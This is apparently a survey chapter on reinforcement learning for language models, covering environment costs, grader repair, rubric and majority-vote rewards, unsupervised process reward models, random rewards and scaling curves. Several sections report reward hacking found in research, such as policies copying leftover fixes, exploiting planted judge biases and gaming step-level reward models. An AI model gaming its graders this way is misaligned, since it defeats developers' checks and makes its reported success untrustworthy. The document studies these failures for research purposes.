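| As published | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens, the length in 2025 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| Computing at a third of the customer price | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 16 rollouts | $7.50 | $120 | $600 |
| 16 rollouts and a third of the price | $2.50 | $40 | $200 |

Some omissions instead make the calculation understate the compute needed. It covers only the generation of rollouts, but updating the weights takes chips too. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) measured two training runs. The first used one chip for updates for every three that generated rollouts, and the second used equal numbers. Harder tasks also justify larger groups of rollouts, and the paper gives 64 as an example for writing low-level programs for graphics chips.

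Even if the $2,400 training cost is right, a lab shouldn't necessarily spend a similar amount on the task. Raising the price of a task from $200 to $2,000 increases the combined cost of task and training from $2,600 to $4,400, so the more expensive task is worth buying if a model learns at least 69% more from it. With the $200 training cost in the last row, the combined cost rises from $400 to $2,200, and the model has to learn 5.5 times as much. Erdil and colleagues give no measurement of how much more a model learns from an expensive task. They also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and their post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs building such tasks.

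Ryan Greenblatt reached a lower figure a few weeks later in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that does not sell tasks. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a lab might run 100 to 1,000 of them on a hard software task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. On this reasoning, spending within a factor of ten of the computing cost on each environment could still make sense. A billion dollars would then buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or ten million at $100.

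The two estimates differ mainly in the cost of a rollout. Mechanize's figure of 320 rollouts, 64 in each of five runs, is within Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt expected labs to train on many smaller tasks with shorter transcripts, so the average cost would be well below that of the hardest tasks. A reader of the Redwood Research essay objected that 100 rounds of 100 rollouts would make 10,000, far more than Greenblatt had allowed. That count seems fair for an environment with many tasks, but a single task would seldom appear in every round.

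In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt said that Mechanize had probably overstated how much an average environment would cost by a factor of ten or more. Greenblatt also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on computing for reinforcement learning. Labs had an established way to buy more chips but no comparable way to buy good environments.

### How the forecasts turned out

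Mechanize's year ended in August 2026. The interviews, about halfway through it, put the usual maximum price at $2,000. The nearest later prices come from China and are for a different product, records of people's activity that don't include a grader. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that labs were paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, for a record of one user's behavior in an application. A complete record of someone carrying out a piece of work could sell for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500. A few thousand dollars may now be normal for the most demanding tasks, but the published prices don't show that it is normal overall.

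Mechanize's prediction that buyers would come to care more about quality looks better. Huxiu reports that labs have started to calculate the return on purchased data by training with and without it, and that they have blacklisted vendors whose data was poor. This comparison requires extra training runs and measures a whole purchase at once, so a lab can use it to decide which vendor to drop but not to identify which tasks were bad.

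Total spending is harder to establish because most figures mix environments with other training data. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. An investor's estimate in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* was that the company actually spent tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and that this would grow three to five times into 2026. At that rate, $50 million would grow to between $150 million and $250 million, well short of $1 billion.

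The newest firm number is Mercor's revenue. The company, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarized. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so most of the money pays for people's time.

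The share of that revenue that comes from environments is unknown. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs environments, only in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, and reports that no separate estimate exists for environments.

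Spending on computing is far larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Even the full $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed would be about 5% of that, although the two companies differ in size and research computing includes more than reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own computing commitments had reached roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market listing documents. These figures are consistent with Greenblatt's expectation that environments would remain a small part of total spending. They also mean that the price of tasks is a minor obstacle for the largest labs, which are held back more by the time it takes to make a task work.

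### Repairing graders and tuning difficulty

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the first thing they look for in an environment is robustness against reward hacking. If the task is to fix a bug, for instance, the repository may still contain the later change that fixed it, and a policy that finds that change can copy the answer. The vendor has to run a strong model on the task, read the high-scoring attempts, close any loopholes the model used, and repeat. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". Models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year, but reward hacking remained a top priority.

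Checking a grader for loopholes is slow, partly because a test that finds none is only weak evidence that none exist. Another model may find a loophole that the first one missed, and the policy in a long training run makes far more attempts than the vendor could afford to run. Buyers can justify a high price by reusing a task in later runs, but this exposes its grader to stronger policies than the ones the vendor tested it on.

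The vendor also has to get the difficulty right, because the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical scores. Several interviewees wanted the policy to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a solve rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 80% with 64 rollouts and 96% with 128.

Checking this takes a lot of compute. At Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout, 64 attempts cost $480 before any training, more than the price of a cheap task. If all 64 fail, the vendor still doesn't know whether the task is impossible or just hard, since a task with a 2% solve rate produces 64 failures about 27% of the time. One founder's solution was to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer, which doubles the expert work on the tasks that already take experts longest.

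A task that starts at the right difficulty becomes too easy as the policy improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time, and including some tasks it can't yet solve at all, because those may become learnable later in the run. A lab therefore needs tasks of varying difficulty for each skill.

Chen and colleagues measured what happens when the spread of task difficulty is wrong. In a run with GLM-5, a large open model, on software tasks, the policy solved 55% of the problems in all 16 attempts. Average reward stayed flat, and the system discarded so many rollouts that the 128 chips that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting for usable ones. In another run, with a Qwen model, the tasks were slightly too hard. The number of groups without a single success jumped after the first update and took time to come back down.

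### Waiting for long tasks

A policy can answer a mathematics problem without outside help, but for a software task it has to run programs, wait for the output and try again. In the GLM-5 run, tool calls per attempt rose from about 20 to 51 during training and the text per turn also grew, so each grade took longer to obtain as the policy improved.

The slowest attempts cause the most delay. In a third run by Chen and colleagues, one attempt took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. When they tried to run 960 attempts at once, they exceeded their account limits with the container hosting company, and some containers took an hour to start. This startup delay seems avoidable, since Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at the same time.

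Trainers can also avoid waiting for slow rollouts. In the Qwen run on software tasks, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones, 60% of the total, once the batch was full. This wastes compute and could bias training toward tasks that finish quickly. Another method saves unfinished rollouts and resumes them in a later batch, but the system then has to save the state of their containers too.

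The most widely used remedy is to keep updating the policy while older attempts are still running. An attempt then finishes under a newer policy than the one that started it, and training becomes unstable if the gap grows too large. Chen and colleagues allowed a gap of at most 16 updates in two of their runs. Limiting the gap also limits how much time overlapping can save. If every attempt takes eight hours, 1,000 updates would take 333 days in sequence, or about 21 days with 16 updates per attempt. If every attempt takes a month, 1,000 updates would take more than five years even with that overlap, however many chips the lab owns.

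Long tasks also provide little information per unit of compute, because a model may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single pass or fail. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than learning to predict the next token of existing text. When good examples are easy to find but good graders are not, labs sometimes skip the reward and train the model to imitate one successful attempt.

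### Generating tasks automatically

Public code repositories contain millions of past fixes, so one way to avoid slow human work is to have a program convert them into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, was built this way. The process starts with about 450,000 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a repository) from 30,000 repositories. A filter keeps those that the maintainers accepted, that describe the problem adequately and that add or change tests. A language model then reads the installation files and writes instructions for setting up the container. Finally, the program runs the tests before and after applying the original fix, as a vendor would for the `average` task.

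Only 21,336 tasks survived, 4.7% of the pull requests, but nobody had to write any of them by hand. At the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, the same number of tasks would have cost between $4.3 million and $43 million. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

SWE-smith raises the yield by creating the bugs. It installs a repository once, in its current working state, and then damages the code in one of four ways:

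- A language model adds a subtle error to a working function.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or deleting a loop.
- A language model undoes the effect of a real pull request.
- The program combines several bugs that already work into one harder task.

A bug counts only if it makes at least one existing test fail. The original code is a known solution to every task, and one installation can supply many tasks. However, artificial bugs may not resemble the ones people make. Kourabi and Patel expect labs to use both methods on the same repositories. They also believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups for their private code, which is fresh material that competitors can't copy.

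Running the tests shows that a task is solvable, but not that its grader is fair. The `average` task would pass all of these execution checks, although its hidden test requires a return value that the user's report never mentioned. Such flaws can be common even after human screening. Developers had reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified by hand, yet Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using the set after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 it checked. If OpenAI chose those 138 because models kept failing them, the rate for the whole set is lower, since faulty tests can cause every model to fail. In training, a task that no model can pass mostly wastes computing. Tests that accept wrong solutions do more harm, and reviewing only failed problems wouldn't reveal them.

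Automatic construction works best for code because the repositories, tests and fixes already exist. For office software, somebody has to build the application too. Language models can copy a website quickly, but one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most such copies are too buggy to be useful. Greenblatt expected AI help with this work to increase gradually, with no sudden point at which models could take it over. In the meantime, builders can save work by producing many related tasks from a single adjustable template, though the tasks will be less varied.

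### Work that nobody can rerun

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that the supply of graders is only half of the problem. Patel notes that models improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, although it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted. He suggests that tasks also need "grindability", meaning that a lab can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a policy can each repair their own copy of a repository, but they can't each practice on Amazon's real checkout page because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

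Patel acknowledges other explanations for the slow progress, including a shortage of training data with images and the length of video, which takes about a million tokens per hour. The market also weakens the example somewhat. At $20,000 each, 200 website replicas cost $4 million, which is very little for a large lab, so simple websites have become grindable. Owners of popular software can go further, and Google already has Docs, Sheets and Gmail. Other companies have formed partnerships with labs, though it isn't public how much these involve building environments.

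The argument is stronger for work whose outcome depends on other people, such as Patel's examples of winning a court case, building a business or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can return to the first day and try a thousand variations to find out which decision mattered. Faster containers and better tests don't help with this. Labs are betting that skills from tasks they can rerun will carry over to work they can't. Patel treats this as an open question and proposes that models learn from their actual jobs, for example by working with someone for a week and then receiving a thumbs up or down. That would give the model realistic practice, but only one verdict per week from each user.

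Some vendors are instead buying records of past work. The data company micro1 has committed to spending $1 billion in 12 months on companies' internal data for training agents (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). Such records can supply realistic documents and show how experienced employees handled unusual cases. But they contain only the consequences of the decision someone made, so a grader needs another source of judgment when the policy chooses differently.

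## Rewards where no answer key exists: expert rubrics and agreement between samples

Much useful work has no answer key, test suite or formal statement. If a parent asks a chatbot about a toddler's fever, a good reply might ask about other symptoms, give a safe dose or send the family to hospital, so a program can't grade it by comparing it with a stored answer. Developers have tried two other sources of reward for such tasks. In the first, experts list what a good reply contains, and a language model checks replies against the list. The second uses no outside judgment and rewards the policy when its attempts at the same question agree with each other.

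### What physicians supplied for HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle medical conversations. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports 262 physicians from 60 countries, 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or almost ten criteria per conversation. Each criterion names one thing that a reply should or should not do. If each criterion took five minutes to write, the full set would have taken about 4,000 hours. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and collecting real ones would have added to the work.

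The language model GPT-4.1 then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its decisions with 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. The measure was macro F1, which averages the model's performance on met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

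That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so much of their agreement could be due to chance. Their Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.38, close to that of DeepMind's graders on solutions with correct answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest and most lenient graders would change little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Fuller scenarios might therefore help, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

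*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports a smaller check on 52 of the original English cases. Model graders agreed with physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with each other, scoring between 0.667 and 0.674 compared with 0.728.

### From criteria to a training reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used lists of criteria to train a policy. If w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

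reward = Σ w × c / Σ w

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A *pitfall*, a common mistake the reply should avoid, has a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical replies. Reply A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Reply B recommends 150 and explains the danger of more, but shows no arithmetic.

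| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
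| Reward | | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous reply earns slightly more than the safe one. The result also depends on how strictly the judge reads the criterion about showing the calculation, because its full wording includes going on to mention the reduced dose. A strict judge would not give reply A those points, and its reward would fall to 0.38.

Checking criteria one at a time also requires many judgments. The medical training set has about 20,000 questions with 7.5 criteria each, so one pass with 16 rollouts per question takes about 2.4 million judgments. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which takes about 320,000 judgments and gave the best results.

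The table compares several methods of training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model as the judge. The scores come from 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the reply without guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the reply with a reference answer | 31.7% |
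| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as the experts' own if it had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics did no better than a plain comparison with a reference answer. Having models write the rubrics therefore saves experts some work, but someone still has to supply the reference answers.

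The details of the rubric mattered less. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini rewarded the policy during training and also graded the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have scored well on both. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, partly address this concern. Policies trained on science rubrics scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than those trained with an unguided judge.

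### How policies exploit judges

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that penalize bad reasoning even when the answer is right. It also describes a project in which combining answer checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

However, judges become less reliable when a policy is trained against them. *Checking the Checkers* compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet science criteria. During training on the medical rubrics, the policy appeared to meet more and more criteria, but the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

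A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared replies without seeing the rubric, they preferred the policy's replies from before training on 78.4% of prompts. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the policy had evidently learned to satisfy the written criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

Other researchers planted eight biases in judges to see whether policies would find them. The policies exploited six, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. This is the same over-optimization that occurs with fixed reward models. Policies can also exploit judges that reason before scoring. In one project, a policy trained with such a judge learned to write text that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers treated as ground truth.

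DeepSeekMath-V2 dealt with weak judging by training its verifier on expert scores, which again requires experts' time. The other approach, rewarding agreement between samples, uses neither experts nor a judge.

### Rewarding the most common answer

When a model answers a question many times, the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

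1. Sample 64 solutions and extract their answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution that matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. Update the policy with GRPO on 32 of the solutions.

The table shows accuracy before and after this training, which Zuo and colleagues ran separately on each test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
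|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as when it trained on the test's real answers. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the policy had not simply settled on answers to particular questions.

The gains were smaller where the model was weaker to begin with. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and 17 on the hardest. A Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

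### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a policy attempts 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 sixteen times. Seven rollouts make the same slip and end in −1, five correctly end in 11, and the other four give assorted wrong answers, so −1 wins the vote. With an answer key, GRPO would give each correct rollout an advantage of +1.48. With the vote in place of the key, each correct rollout would get −0.88, and each rollout that ends in −1 would get +1.13.

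Training then makes −1 more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. For illustration, the table assumes that each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.3 and reduces the probabilities of the other answers in proportion.

| Rounds of training | Share answering −1 (average reward) | Share answering 11 (true accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 31% |
| 5 | 74% | 14% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% |
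| 20 | 99% | 0.4% |

The reward rises throughout, so the training curve looks healthy. But after 20 rounds, all 16 rollouts give the same answer about 90% of the time. Groups of identical answers provide no training signal, and the policy cannot recover.

This makes the result on AIME surprising, because at the start the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. When the majority answer was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call these cases "lucky hits".

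This explanation is incomplete. Suppose that among 16 rollouts, the most common answer is wrong and appears three times, the right answer appears once, and 12 other wrong answers appear once each. Then 12 of the 16 rewards are correct, or 75%, but the vote rewards 3 of the 15 wrong rollouts and not the one right rollout. J, the quantity used earlier for noisy checkers, is therefore −0.2, and training on this question moves the policy the wrong way.

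The improvement must therefore come from questions where the vote is right, and from whatever carries over from them to other questions. The trained model's 40.2% on AIME is consistent with this, since it is close to the 37% of questions whose first vote was correct. But some skill does carry over, since the small Qwen model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of a 16-way vote of the original model.

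### Gains followed by collapse

Longer runs have gone badly. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used the consensus of 16 solutions as the reward. The policy at first kept pace with one trained on real answers, but collapsed after 150 steps, when it had learned to give identical wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the same pattern across many projects. Majority rewards can help on small sets of questions, but one comparison on full-sized training sets found that every reward derived from the model's own output eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one of those runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another project, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

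In one experiment, average accuracy stayed level or rose across three models, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. Training had mostly made them more consistent on problems they could already solve.

Several 2026 projects try to catch the problem early. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding every minority answer, since one of them may be correct on hard questions. But no statistic computed from the answers alone can establish whether a confident majority is correct.

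A small amount of outside checking helps much more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check solutions before the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in one project when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another project, requiring a Lean proof of the majority answer gave an average accuracy of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on ground-truth answers.

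### Problems that the model sets for itself

TTRL still needs people to supply the questions. Absolute Zero, published in 2025, has one model both write and solve the problems. The problems are about short Python programs, so running the program shows whether an answer is correct.

Each problem combines a program, an input and an output, and hides one of the three. For example, the model might propose a program that computes 3 × (x − 2), together with the input 11. A code executor runs it and records the output, 27. This makes three kinds of task possible:

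- Given the program and the input 11, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 27, find an input that produces it.
- Given several pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

The executor rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs on repeated runs. It also checks the solutions. For the second task, it runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any input that gives 27.

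The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt fails. A problem with a 25% solve rate earns 0.75, while one the model always or never solves earns 0. This encourages the model to write harder problems as it improves, automating the difficulty tuning that vendors of training environments do by hand.

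Absolute Zero trains without human-written questions and answers, but a Python interpreter still determines the correct answer in every round. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, even if most samples agree on it. Relying on the interpreter also limits the method to problems that a short, deterministic program can express, which excludes tasks such as replying to a worried parent.

### Scoring steps without labels

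*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without human step labels or known answers. The method, uPRM, starts from the probabilities that a general language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

Take the faulty solution that ends in x = −1. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first line, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The four possible verdicts then score as follows:

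- first error in line 1: 0.1
- first error in line 2: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- first error in line 3: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504
- no error: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216

The verdict with the highest score correctly places the error in line 3. To get better judgments, uPRM scores about 13 solutions together in one long prompt, so that the verdicts on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But the joint score can also rise when every solution gets the same verdict. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty if more than roughly three quarters of the verdicts are "first step wrong" or "no error". They then use reinforcement learning to train the PRM to choose verdicts with a high joint score.

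On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, uPRM averages an F1 of 48.4. The same language model averages 37.2 when it scores each solution separately, and the PRM that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on human labels averages 56.5. On the hardest of the four sets, uPRM finds only 34% of the errors.

uPRM did better as a training reward. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's rule, which credits steps according to the lowest score, and compared uPRM with answer checks and with an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Asterisks mark results from the last usable checkpoint before reward hacking.

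| Policy | Answer checks | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed early | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed early | 48.6* |

The two policies specialized in mathematics completed all 532 training steps with uPRM and showed no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit uPRM at around training step 100, by writing one sensible reasoning step and then stopping. uPRM was still more robust than the PRM trained on human labels, but R1-Zero's training was about 20 times as long as the 532-step runs.

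ScalePRM labels each step of a solution as correct or incorrect by taking a majority vote over a model's repeated checks. Rahman and colleagues had one Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, then checked every solution 16 times, for about a million checks in total. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the checks that matched the vote.

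| Source of the labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One reading | 63.9 |
| Reading with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 |
| Vote over 16 readings | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer misled the larger model, which then accepted flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. The result depends partly on that model's strength. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced it, the vote still helped, but the score was 65.1.

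As with DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated checks, the vote can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The team labelled 788 steps by hand. Their labels agreed with single readings on 76% of the steps and with the vote on 89%. If the errors in the 16 readings were independent, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. So most of the remaining errors are probably ones the model repeats, as in the example where the majority answers −1.

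Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.4% across six benchmarks when trained with rewards from a version of the PRM that explains its judgments, compared with 43.9% when trained with rewards from answer checks. On the three largest benchmarks, the PRM's lead was between 1.7 and 2.7 points.

The policy also learned to exploit the reward. It added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM scored that one instead. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. Strict formatting rules stopped it from adding unrelated problems. The team could recognize that exploit because test accuracy fell to nearly zero while the reward was at its maximum, but measuring test accuracy requires an answer key.

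Both methods rely on earlier human work. The solutions used to train uPRM came from PRM800K, where OpenAI had used an answer key to select them. Both methods also get their judgments from general Qwen models, which presumably learned to recognize a correct line of algebra largely from textbooks and marked solutions. The methods avoid new labels in mathematics, where such material is plentiful, but neither has been tried in a field where the underlying model is a poor judge.

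### Random rewards that raised scores

A policy can improve even when its reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one assigned at random regardless of the answer. The table shows the gains on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority answer | 27.1 |
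| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The effect was largely specific to Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit then favors whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in Python code, which tends to go with right answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement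 learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of solutions with this kind of reasoning rose from about 65% to over 90%.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated calculation problems, which Qwen could not have memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this retrieval inside the network and also concludes that spurious rewards activate memorization shortcuts.

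Memorization may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards can help even without contaminated tests, and that the limit on updates makes a model's output more predictable, but this predictability alone does not improve accuracy. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can lower the starting score, so part of an apparent gain may be the model recovering the right format. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxing alone is consistent with this.

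*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested models at different stages of pretraining. Early versions barely improved with either true or random rewards. Later versions learned from true rewards, and some from the middle of training also reached high accuracy with random rewards. A random reward can therefore bring out an ability the model already has, but it can't teach the model which answers are right.

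This affects how much the label-free results prove. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, but random rewards raised the same model's score on the same test by 21.4. TTRL's 15.1-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B is smaller but more convincing, because random rewards do little for Llama models. When Rahman and colleagues trained with random rewards as a control for ScalePRM, accuracy stayed at its starting level, so their improvement probably comes from the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues report no such control for uPRM, and all three of their policies were Qwen models. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 projects in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy used Qwen.

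## What more reinforcement learning buys: measurements of scaling

Random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything new. Most of the runs described so far were also too short to show where the gains stop. A group working mainly at Meta published the first large-scale study of that question in October 2025.

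### Fitting a curve to the gains

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 problems held out from this set 16 times, and a program checked the answers. The pass rate is the share of attempts that were correct.

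The study that produced the ScaleRL recipe first tested design choices one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones. Its largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's, though on newer chips. That run involved scoring about 15 million rollouts, nearly three times as many as R1-Zero's.

To describe a run, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

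R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

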